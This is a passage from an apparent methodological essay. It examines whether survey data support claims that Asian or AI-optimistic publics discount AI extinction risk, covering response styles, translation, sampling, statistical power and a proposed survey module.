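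He traced the problem to the state totals, which show how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both. The Ipsos figures on excitement and nervousness likewise don't show how many people felt both. They are consistent with any correlation between the two feelings from −0.40 to +0.67 in India, and from −0.55 to +0.37 in China, so excited people in either country could be more or less nervous than others.

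The link between hearing about AI and worrying about it seems to reverse when the comparison is between countries rather than within them. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI correlates at about +0.36 with the share who were more concerned than excited, so publics that had heard more about AI look somewhat more worried. Within countries, Poushter and colleagues found nearly the opposite. People with less education had generally heard less about AI and were more concerned about it. Young adults had heard more than older people almost everywhere, and in 18 countries they were less likely to be mainly concerned.

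Age or schooling may explain those differences better than knowledge of AI does, and a correlation of +0.36 among 25 countries could be due to chance. Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that Indians show little concern because they know little about AI. That idea rests partly on a comparison between countries, and the comparison between groups of people suggests the opposite.

Comparing countries can test the regional claim that Asian publics discount the risk of extinction, but not the individual claim that people who are optimistic about AI's benefits do. South Korea's high agreement with the extinction statement therefore counts against the regional claim but leaves the individual claim open.

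### A correlation that depends on Japan

A handful of percentages can mislead even as evidence about countries. Across the eight Asian publics in the Ipsos survey, an average of 71% of people were excited and 48.6% were nervous. To calculate a correlation, we multiply each country's distance from the first average by its distance from the second, then add up the products.

| Public | Excited, points from average | Nervous, points from average | Product |
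|---|---|---|---|
| China | +12 | −8.6 | −104 |
| India | +8 | +14.4 | +115 |
| Thailand | +6 | +12.4 | +74 |
| Indonesia | +5 | −5.6 | −28 |
| South Korea | +3 | −8.6 | −26 |
| Malaysia | 0 | +4.4 | 0 |
| Singapore | −10 | +9.4 | −94 |
| Japan | −24 | −17.6 | +423 |

The unrounded products add up to 361. Dividing by 956 puts this sum on a scale from −1 to +1 and gives a correlation of about +0.38. The 956 is the square root of 954 × 958, the sums of the squared distances in the two columns. A writer could report that Asian publics that are more excited also tend to be more nervous.

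But Japan alone contributes +423, and the other seven countries add up to −62. If we leave Japan out and recalculate the averages, the correlation is about −0.29, and the same writer could report that excited publics are less nervous. Leaving out Singapore as well brings it to −0.07. If we keep all eight and add Australia and New Zealand, where Ipsos found 40% excited and 65% nervous, it is −0.28.

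These numbers are correct, but they cover too few countries to settle the matter. With eight countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 in either direction before statisticians would usually rule out chance. Readers can test a trend line on a chart of Asian countries by covering one point at a time and checking whether the trend remains. The surveys that asked about extinction cover even fewer Asian countries, so a trend line through their results would be even weaker evidence.

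### Habits of answering

Japan is low on both excitement and nervousness about AI. The Japanese may have mild feelings about AI, or they may be less inclined to agree with survey statements in general. In the international chart in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), Japan consistently has some of the lowest agreement with eight statements about AI, some favourable and some not. Dislike of AI alone would not explain this, because people who disliked AI would agree more with the unfavourable statements.

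A response style is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on the question. Common ones are agreeing readily, disagreeing readily, choosing the middle of a scale and choosing its ends. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) measured the last two among 5,162 students in their eleventh year of school, who answered 57 questions about education and themselves on seven-point scales.

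| Students in | Times they chose the midpoint, out of 57 | Times they chose either end, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Taiwan | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 11.7 | 15.0 |

Japanese students chose the midpoint for 30% of the questions and American students for 21%, a gap of 9 points. In Pew's survey, the gap between Japan and the United States on "equally concerned and excited" was 17 points. If a habit of that size carried over from school questions to AI, it could account for about half of the gap. But Germany, at 53%, ranked third among the 25 countries for that answer, behind South Korea and Japan, so a large middle group isn't necessarily a sign of an East Asian habit.

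Chen and colleagues then checked whether these response habits had distorted their comparisons. They merged the seven points into three, so that it no longer mattered how extreme an answer was, and then dropped the midpoint answers. Japanese and American students had differed clearly on 47 of the 57 questions. They still differed on 46 after the first correction and 47 after the second. Canadians and Americans, whose answers were closer to begin with, differed clearly on 27 questions before the corrections and 16 after. So response style explains small gaps between countries quite well but very large ones poorly.

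Studies with more countries find larger contrasts, including within Asia. Anne-Wil Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures* (2017) summarises her 2006 study of 26 countries, in which Japanese respondents agreed least often, disagreed most often and chose middle answers most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle, but they agreed about as often as the average country and seldom disagreed. Malaysia and India showed the reverse of the Chinese pattern on nearly all the measures. Ethnic Chinese respondents in Malaysia generally fell between Malays and respondents in China.

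The best evidence that Indians readily agree with survey statements comes from marketing research. Tellis and Chandrasekaran (2010), in *Does Culture Matter*, surveyed 5,569 people in 15 countries and found the most "yea-saying" in Brazil and India and the most "nay-saying" in the Netherlands and Japan. People in Singapore and Italy were the most likely to give answers that made them look good. These habits led to wrong conclusions about which publics were most open to innovation, judging by how widely new products had spread in each country. Asking people how open they are to innovation is uncomfortably close to asking whether new AI products excite them.

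There is less evidence for South Korea. Che and Lee note in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans* that researchers have often assumed that Koreans, Chinese and Japanese prefer the midpoint of a response scale, but that few have shown it.

Each habit would distort questions about benefit and questions about extinction in its own way.

| Habit | Where researchers have found it | Effect on "AI has more benefits than drawbacks" | Effect on agreement with the extinction statement |
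|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing readily | India | Too many optimists | Too much agreement |
| Disagreeing readily | Japan | Too few optimists | Too little agreement |
| Choosing the middle | Japan, Taiwan, China | Too few optimists, if there is a middle option | Too little agreement, if there is a middle option |
| Giving the answer that looks good | Singapore | Depends on which answer people think is respectable | Depends on which answer people think is respectable |

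In India, then, the habit would make the public look both optimistic and alarmed, and could hide some discounting of the risk. In Japan, it would make the public seem to care little about extinction even if people there cared as much as anyone else.

A habit of choosing the middle answer can bias results in either direction, depending on the question format. Suppose a woman in Osaka thinks extinction very unlikely but usually picks the middle option. If the pollster offers "neither agree nor disagree", she adds nothing to the share who take the risk seriously. If the pollster asks for a probability from 0 to 100%, she answers 50% and appears to be one of the most alarmed people in the survey. Japan's average probability could therefore be misleadingly high, while its level of agreement with the extinction statement could be misleadingly low.

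Ipsos found that 63% of Indians and 31% of Japanese were nervous about AI. For a habit of agreeing with survey statements to explain the whole gap, about 46% of Indians would have to agree automatically, since 46 automatic agreers plus 31% of the other 54 comes to 63. That seems far too many, but half that number, combined with some reluctance to agree in Japan, could still explain much of the gap.

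### Who answers, and what they have heard

Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan and South Korea and face to face in India and Indonesia. Ipsos surveyed people online in most countries but interviewed most of its Indian sample face to face. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI and, in every country, to have heard a lot about it. Online panels presumably overrepresent these people, so they should make a public look keener on AI than it is. The effect on worry about extinction is harder to guess, because people who have heard more about AI have also had more chances to hear the warnings.

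Interviewing in person doesn't solve the problem if the pollster mostly reaches people who know about AI. In India, 46% of adults told Pew that they had heard about AI, 14% a lot and 32% a little. If, as an extreme case, Ipsos's Indian respondents represent only this 46% and all other Indian adults have no feelings about AI, then 36% of Indian adults would be excited and 29% nervous, instead of 79% and 63%. The share who are both would be at least 19%, instead of at least 42%.

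But some people who haven't heard of AI still say how they feel about it. In several countries, more people told Pew how AI made them feel than said they had heard of it.

| Public | Heard a lot about AI | Heard a little | Said how AI makes them feel | Said how they feel without reporting that they had heard of AI, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 18% | 36% | 95% | 41% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 74% | 28% |
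| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 99% | 21% |
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 99% | 10% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 98% | 3% |

At least four in ten Indonesians described their feelings about AI even though they had not said they had heard or read anything about it. Many of them must have formed an opinion on the spot, and "equally concerned and excited" is an easy answer to give about something unfamiliar. A question about extinction would be even harder for them, and their answers would probably depend heavily on its exact wording.

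Indians gave no answer much more often than Indonesians did, and pollsters have to decide how to count such people. If 20% of Indians in a poll worry about extinction from AI, 30% don't and 50% don't know, a newspaper could report that 80% aren't worried, that 30% aren't, or, leaving out those who don't know, that 60% aren't. If it then compared the 80% with a figure from a Japanese sample in which almost everybody answered, Indians would appear to discount the risk when many of them had never considered it.

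India's connected, urban public is worth surveying because it uses AI and is more likely to influence policy. But that doesn't justify calling the result "what Indians think" or comparing it with a Japanese sample that comes much closer to representing the whole country.

### What translation changes

Ipsos reported in English that 31% of people in Japan said AI products made them nervous. An English version of its Japanese press release, PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), gives the same 31% as the share who feel "anxious". The difference may come only from the translation of the release. But if the Japanese questionnaire used a word closer to "anxious", respondents in Japan may have needed a stronger or longer-lasting feeling to agree than respondents elsewhere did, and the wording would then partly explain a low figure for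 Japan.

Even a correct translation can change how strong a word is. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites an experiment that measured how strong people found standard survey phrases. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87. The equivalent Japanese phrases scored 91 and 101, so "good" in Japanese was stronger than "very good" in English. If "somewhat concerned" were also stronger in Japanese, fewer people would choose it, and adding the "somewhat" and "very" responses together would understate concern in Japan. Translation could also change the strength of several words in the extinction statement, including "risk", "mitigating" and "priority".

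Surveying every country in English doesn't solve the problem. Harzing and colleagues report that countries differ less when people answer in English than when they answer in their own language. One explanation is that people who lack confidence in a foreign language choose middle answers. An English questionnaire in Delhi or Kuala Lumpur could therefore make opinion look milder than it is, and it would leave out everyone who doesn't read English.

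### Repairs and their limits

The simplest correction is to compare answers that the same people gave in the same questionnaire. If Indians readily agree with survey statements, that should raise both their reported excitement and their reported nervousness, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect. Excitement exceeds nervousness by 43 points in China, 34 in South Korea, 33 in Indonesia, 18 in Malaysia, 16 in India, Thailand and Japan, and 3 in Singapore. Nervousness exceeds excitement by 25 points in New Zealand and 31 in Australia.

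On this measure, Japan no longer stands out but is level with India and Thailand, and Singapore has the least favourable balance of the eight countries. Japanese respondents may therefore seem cool towards AI partly because they are less inclined to agree with survey statements in general. But subtracting nervousness from excitement puts the two back on a single either-or scale, so India and Japan get the same score even though a larger share of Indians must feel both.

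A questionnaire could treat extinction the same way by asking how worried people are about it and several other dangers. If people in one country reported high worry about every danger and people in another reported low worry, it would be more useful to compare how AI ranked among the dangers in each country.

Comparing optimists with other people inside one country also avoids the differences between countries, but it doesn't fully remove the effects of response styles. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas point out in *Response Styles in Survey Research* that response styles affect correlations between answers as well as average answers. Suppose that 10% of people agree with everything. Among the other 90%, half are optimists, half worry about extinction, and the correlation between the two is −0.12, the average for the unhurried Australian students. In the whole sample, the correlation shrinks to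 about −0.02, so the people who agree with everything hide most of the tendency of optimists to worry less.

Surveys can also ask people to rank things instead of rating them. Harzing and colleagues compared the two formats among 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 business students in 16 countries. Some rated statements on five- or seven-point scales. For the ranking task, students read short descriptions of a problem at work and picked the three best solutions. Students used the middle and the ends of the scale less with seven points than with five, but the longer scale did very little about differences in how readily people agreed. Ranking removed both problems, because students picking a top three can't agree with everything or choose the middle.

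The survey in the slides by Gallego and colleagues used both formats, which makes it unusually valuable for comparing Asian publics. But rankings, such as those of threats to humanity, can only show whether people put extinction below other harms, not whether they think it is unlikely. Long lists can also make rankings unstable. Harzing and colleagues note that this happened when people were asked to rank 18 values, probably because few people can keep that many options apart.

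Pollsters can also remove the midpoint. *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias* (1998), a study of managers in China, Japan, Hong Kong and three Western countries, found that scales with an even number of options reduced the tendency to answer in the middle. But these scales force people who really are undecided to choose a side, and many people may be undecided about extinction.

Some researchers correct the answers afterwards by subtracting each person's average answer across the questionnaire from their answer to each question, so that agreement counts for less from someone who agrees with nearly everything. Harzing and colleagues warn that this can remove real differences, because it is very hard to separate habit from opinion in a high score. The correction works best when the questionnaire covers many unrelated subjects. If all the questions are about AI, a low average may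 reflect a real view of AI, which the correction would erase. Pollsters also can't reuse a correction from a different survey. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences in response style between nationalities change with the form of the question, so Japanese students' answers to seven-point questions about school are a poor guide to how Japanese adults answer a four-point question about extinction.

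Anchoring vignettes, a more ambitious fix, are short descriptions of imaginary people. A survey about extinction might describe Mina, who has heard that AI could end humanity and hardly ever thinks about it, and Ravi, who thinks about it every week and has written to his member of parliament. Respondents rate Mina's, Ravi's and their own concern on the same scale, from 1 (not at all concerned) to 4 (very concerned).

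Suppose a woman in Japan rates Mina's concern 1, her own 2 and Ravi's 3, while a man in India rates Mina's 2, his own 3 and Ravi's 4. Both place themselves between Mina and Ravi, which suggests that they are about equally concerned and that his rating of himself is higher only because he uses higher numbers. Counting how many people in each country place themselves below Mina, between the two or above Ravi makes the comparison depend much less on how people in each country use the scale.

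The method assumes that people judge the imaginary characters by the same standard as themselves. A modest respondent might rate Ravi as very concerned while playing down an equal concern of her own. The method also assumes that the descriptions mean the same thing everywhere, which brings back the problem of translation. Writing to a member of parliament may be ordinary in one country and drastic in another. Vignettes lengthen the interview too, and they don't correct for whom the pollster reached. Members of an online panel in Mumbai could rate themselves accurately against Mina and Ravi, but the panel could still leave out Indians who have never heard of AI.

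## Testing the claim with existing data and with a new survey

Comparing optimists with other people in the same country requires a survey that asked everyone about both AI's benefits and catastrophe. A few surveys come close. Before looking at the data, a researcher should write down which results would count for the claim and which against it, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. For example, a writer could explain less worry among optimists by saying that liking AI makes it seem safe, or more worry by saying that keen people follow the news and have heard the warnings.

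### What each claim predicts

In this table, "concerned" means taking extinction seriously on the researcher's chosen question, which may be about likelihood, worry or priority.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists must discount extinction (logical) | Hardly any optimists are concerned, no more than careless answers could produce | Clearly more optimists are concerned than that |
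| Optimists discount it more than other people in their country (individual) | Optimists are less concerned by 10 points or more, and the margin of error excludes zero | The margin of error excludes a gap as large as 10 points |
| Asian publics discount it more than Western ones (regional) | The Asian public is less concerned by 5 points or more, on a rating and on a ranking, and the margins exclude zero | The margin of error excludes a gap as large as 5 points |
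| Optimism explains the regional gap | At least half the gap disappears if both countries have the same share of optimists | Less than a quarter of it disappears |

Any other result leaves the claim open. The last row is there because the individual and regional claims are independent of each other.

The thresholds are judgment calls. Ten points is slightly less than the 12-point gap that the weaker of the Australian students' correlations produced in the invented population. The threshold for countries is lower because a 27-point difference in optimism produced a gap of only about 9 points in that population. Anyone can use other thresholds, as long as they choose them before seeing the results.

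Failing to find a gap doesn't by itself refute the claim. Suppose optimists are 2 points less concerned than other people, with a margin of ±6. The true gap is then probably between −4 and 8, which is below the 10 points the individual claim requires, so that claim fails. With a margin of ±9, the range would extend to 11, and the claim would stay open.

The individual claim could also hold for how likely people think extinction is but not for how much they worry about it. The regional claim is about Asian publics in general, so one country that fits it isn't enough to support it.

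### Which files hold the answers

The 2023 Deltapoll survey comes closest, since it covered AI's benefits as well as extinction, biological weapons and loss of control. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation offers the data tables for download. Such tables normally give percentages for each question, split by groups such as age, rather than each person's answers. But testing the claim about individuals would take only one more table per country, with the benefit answers down the side and the extinction answers across the top. Anyone with Deltapoll's file of individual answers could make it in a few minutes.

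However, its question about benefits is either-or. People who think extinction is likely have a good reason to answer "more risks", so the format itself creates some gap between the two groups. A small gap would therefore be more informative than a large one.

The six-country survey by Gallego and colleagues has better questions about risk and far more respondents, about 7,500 per country on average. It covers only two of the four main countries, Japan and India. The early results concern risks and treaties, so the first question for Gallego and colleagues is whether the questionnaire also covered benefits. Political scientists usually post their data when a journal publishes the paper.

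Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, makes its data open to anyone, but its samples are very small once divided by country. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven waves of about 1,075 people each, spread over some 60 countries. A wave of that size that matched the world's population would include about 190 Indians, 16 Japanese, 7 South Koreans and perhaps one Singaporean. Pooling the waves helps only with questions asked in more than one of them.

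The survey's questions are a further obstacle. The main findings in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* are about trust, companionship, children and jobs. They include a usable measure of optimism about benefits (53% expected AI to improve community well-being and 23% expected it to make it worse), but nothing about catastrophe. Still, one commended entry in the project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, a contest for people using the data, was a benchmark on "AI threat", so the questionnaires of all seven waves are worth searching.

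Pew's 2026 survey covers all four main countries, with an average of about 1,170 people in each country outside the United States. The risks it reports are job losses and inequality, so its data can show whether excited people expect fewer ordinary harms, but not whether they dismiss extinction. Pew usually releases respondent-level data some time after the report. The release will probably resemble the one for its 2019–20 science survey, which includes a weight, the full question wording, and each country's interview method and language, but omits some variables to protect respondents. That survey also covers all four countries, and its AI question is whether AI has been good or bad for society.

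The Lloyd's Register Foundation publishes the data from its World Risk Poll, but the poll's question about the next 20 years of AI is either-or and doesn't mention catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022) dates the wave it lists to 2021, two years before the extinction statement. People who answered "mostly help" therefore had little chance to hear the warnings they supposedly discount. The same list has only one entry under Asian surveys, a Kyodo News poll about regulating chatbots, so a researcher who reads Japanese, Korean or Hindi might well find others.

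The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, has added a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Japan and Singapore but not India or South Korea. The question is another either-or one, but the survey also measures many other values, which makes it useful for deciding what to adjust for.

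The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), is the easiest survey to check because its data file, questionnaire and variable descriptions are free to download. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* reports telephone interviews with 1,030 people in India and 1,029 in Japan. The survey probably doesn't ask about extinction, since its subject is human development.

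| Survey | Respondent-level file | Benefit question | Catastrophe question | Sample in the four main countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltapoll, 2023 | Tables only | Either-or | Yes, several | Japan 1,137, South Korea 1,142, Singapore 1,134, India none |
| Six-country survey, 2024 | Early results only | To be confirmed with the researchers | Yes, a rating and a ranking | Japan and India, about 7,500 each if the samples are equal |
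| Global Dialogues | Public | Yes | None among the main findings | Very few per wave, except in India |
| Pew, 2026 | Usually released later | Either-or, with a middle answer | None reported | All four, about 1,170 each on average |
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | Public | Either-or | No | Typically about 1,000 per country |
| World Values Survey, latest wave | Provisional data | Either-or | None in the published analysis | Japan and Singapore only |
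| UNDP, 2025 | Public | To be checked in the questionnaire | Unlikely | Japan 1,029, India 1,030 |

Some polling firms may already have the data needed to test the claim. According to GZERO Media, Public First's 15-country poll covered both whether AI would make society better or worse and what people feared about it. Its samples of about 1,200 people per country are as large as Deltapoll's and much more recent. Gallup's 37-country survey also covers both optimism and concern. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism was ahead overall, with high levels of worry in Western countries. Neither firm would have to release its full dataset, since a table for each country comparing people's optimism with their fears would be enough.

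### The analysis in steps

These steps are written for Deltapoll's answers, but they would work for any file that has both questions.

1. Choose the pair of questions. For Deltapoll, the best pair is the benefit question and the extinction statement. Three countries and three possible risk questions allow nine tests. If no real gap existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 37%. So the researcher should name one main pair and treat the rest as background. She should also decide where to put people who don't know. The simplest rule is to compare those who see more benefits with everyone else, and then to repeat the comparison without the undecided.

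2. Apply the weights. A weight makes each person from an underrepresented group count for more, so that the sample matches the population. Without weights, the result describes whoever happened to answer.

3. Compare the share of concerned people in the two groups, as in the invented population.

4. Adjust for age, education and awareness of AI. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) reports that in South Korea a majority of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with about one in five or fewer of those aged 50 and over. Young adults in India and Singapore are also more likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, as Pew Research Center found. If young people are both keener on AI and more worried about it, age can hide or reverse the pattern.

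5. Compare countries within the same survey. Different pollsters can get very different answers to the same sentence. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement in a poll from July 2023, but Rethink Priorities had found 59% among American adults a month earlier. Comparing one pollster's Japanese figure with another's American one could therefore produce an 11-point gap out of nothing.

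Age can create a misleading link between optimism and concern about extinction. In a hypothetical sample of 500 younger and 500 older people, 80% of the younger people are optimists and 60% are concerned, while 40% of the older people are optimists and 40% are concerned. Within each age group, optimists are exactly as concerned as everyone else. In the whole sample, however, 320 of the 600 optimists are concerned (53%), compared with 180 of the 400 others (45%). This 8-point difference comes entirely from age. Comparing people of the same age, or using a regression that does so for several characteristics at once, removes it.

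Adjusting for every available variable would be a mistake, though. Flanders and Nungsari found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI across the 24 countries. If liking technology makes people feel that AI is safe, as the affect heuristic suggests, adjusting for this optimism would remove part of the effect the claim is about. A researcher could report the gap with and without this adjustment, but the gap without it is the test of the claim.

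The last row of the table of predictions needs one more calculation. Suppose that 75% of people in an Asian country are optimists, and that 45% of the optimists and 65% of the others are concerned. Overall, 50% are concerned (0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 65). In a Western country, 40% are optimists, and 50% of the optimists and 70% of the others are concerned, which makes 62% overall. The gap is 12 points. If the Asian country had the Western share of optimists but kept its own rates of concern, 57% would be concerned (0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 65). The difference in optimism therefore accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and something else must explain the other 5.

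### How large a gap a survey can find

South Korea had Deltapoll's largest Asian sample, with 1,142 people. If 60% of them are optimists, the groups have 685 and 457 people. When about half of each group is concerned, which gives the widest margin, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/685 + 0.25/457) = 0.059,

or about ±6 points. That is the usual 95% margin. A survey can easily miss a true gap of 6 points, though, because the measured gap will fall below the true one about half the time. To find a gap four times in five, the survey needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (the standard error is the square root in the formula), which here is 8.5 points.

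Weighting makes this worse. Hadfield and Konya describe the loss of precision with the design effect, which is 1 plus the variance of the weights divided by the square of their average. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be equally precise. If people over 50 are half of the population but only a fifth of an online sample, each of them gets a weight of 2.5 and everyone else gets 0.625. The design effect is then 1.56, so a sample of 1,142 people has an effective size of 731.

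In its survey for Google, Ipsos adjusts for weighting by widening the interval from ±3.8 to ±5.3 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. The average design effect for Global Dialogues is 3.0. The table applies each design effect to the South Korean sample.

| Design effect | Effective sample | Margin for the gap | True gap found four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1,142 | ±5.9 points | 8.5 points |
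| 1.56 (too few people over 50) | 731 | ±7.4 points | 10.6 points |
| 1.9 (Ipsos for Google) | 587 | ±8.3 points | 11.8 points |
| 3.0 (Global Dialogues) | 376 | ±10.3 points | 14.8 points |

The Global Dialogues figure comes from weighting people to match the whole world, so the figure for a single country would probably be lower. But a full wave, with respondents from everywhere, is equivalent to a sample of only about 189 people for questions on which country, gender and age all matter. Splitting those 189 into optimists and others gives a margin of error of about ±15 points. Hadfield and Konya also point out that weighting can't represent a group the survey didn't reach at all, which matters for rural Indians in online surveys.

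The Deltapoll sample could confirm a gap of the size found among the hurried students, but a gap of 12 points would be near the limit of what it could detect after weighting. Adding other countries doesn't help much with the individual claim. Testing whether the gap between optimists and others is larger in South Korea than in Germany is even harder, because the comparison combines the errors of both gaps. With samples of this size, its margin of error is about ±8 points before weighting.

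The regional claim is easier to test because the test uses whole samples. Comparing 1,142 South Koreans with Deltapoll's 1,164 Germans gives a margin of error of about ±4 points before weighting.

### A short module for a new survey

A new survey could measure optimism and all three senses of discounting in seven questions. Translators would need to test the English drafts below in each language.

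1. "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence, or AI?" (A lot, a little, nothing at all.) This comes first so that nothing later in the survey can influence it. It separates people who have heard the warnings and dismissed them from people who have never heard of AI. Those who answer "nothing at all" would see a one-sentence description of AI before going on.

2. "Over the next 20 years, how much good do you think AI will do for people in [country]?" (None, a little, some, a lot, don't know.)

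3. "Over the next 20 years, how much harm do you think AI will do to people in [country]?" (The same answers.) Separate questions let people report both, and neither asks them to agree with a statement, so a habit of agreeing has less to work on.

4. "What do you think is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? Give any number from 0 (no chance) to 100 (certain). You may use decimals." (Or don't know.) This measures likelihood. The date matches the Rethink Priorities question from 2023. Allowing decimals lets people distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand, and the report should show how many people gave each answer.

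5. "In the past month, how often have you felt worried about each of these?" (Never, once or twice, about once a week, more often, don't know.) The list would be AI causing human extinction, people losing control of AI, AI taking jobs, nuclear war, a new pandemic and an asteroid hitting the Earth. How often someone felt worried is less ambiguous than whether she is "concerned", and "once a week" should survive translation better than "somewhat". The other dangers show who worries about everything. In its 2023 survey, YouGov found that one in ten Americans were concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction on its list, including an alien invasion, while 17% weren't concerned about any.

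6. "Which three of these should the government do most to prevent? Please put them in order." The list would be job losses, scams, false information, loss of privacy, weapons that choose their own targets, people losing control of AI, and human extinction, all caused by AI. This measures priority. Since fear of extinction may turn up as a vote for weapons or loss of control, the researchers should also report how many people chose at least one of the three. Seven items are a lot to remember on the telephone, so interviewers could read out random pairs instead.

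7. The extinction statement, word for word, with "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know" among the answers. This would show whether opinion in Japan, South Korea and Singapore has changed since 2023. It goes last because its mention of pandemics and nuclear war could affect the other answers.

A random half of the sample should answer the good and harm questions before questions 4 to 6, and the other half should answer them afterwards. Someone who has just predicted a lot of good from AI may feel obliged to call extinction unlikely. If the gap between optimists and others appeared only when the benefit question came first, it would be an effect of question order. The order of the items in each list, and of the good and harm questions, should also be random. The published file should record the order each person saw, whereas Pew provides this information only on request.

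The wording of question 4 would also vary, with half of the sample reading "AI" and the other half "AI far more capable than any person". According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51% of people were confident in AI designed for one task, such as translation, and confidence fell when people heard "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". If optimists gave extinction a low chance only when the question said "AI", they were probably thinking of today's apps rather than dismissing the warnings about more powerful systems.

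The survey should include a "don't know" option on the screen, or in the interviewer's script, in every country. Pew Research Center found that in some middle-income countries about four in ten people or more were unsure how AI would affect jobs, and extinction is a much harder question. Without the option, many unsure respondents would guess, perhaps by answering 50%. The report should list "don't know" answers separately from answers of 0%.

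The main analysis should define optimists by question 2 alone, as people who expect "some" or "a lot" of good, so that answers about harm don't affect the measure of optimism. Subtracting expected harm from expected good would recreate an either-or scale, in which expecting more harm automatically lowers a person's optimism score. Because many pollsters define optimism as expecting more good than harm, the researchers should also report results using that definition.

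With a design effect of 1.9, each country needs about 1,600 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. If there were no gap, the same sample would give an 80% chance of refuting the individual claim. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same probability would take about 6,400 respondents per country. Analysing the two wordings of question 4 separately would take 1,600 respondents for each, or 3,200 per country.

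Researchers could test the wording cheaply in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, which invites outside researchers to submit questions and offers help in designing them. According to Prolific, which recruits the participants, the questions are translated into seven languages, so many people in 60 countries must answer in a language that isn't their first. The main survey would need a proper national sample in each country, with face-to-face interviews in India to reach people who are rarely online. It should also include at least two Western countries, because it couldn't test the regional claim without them.
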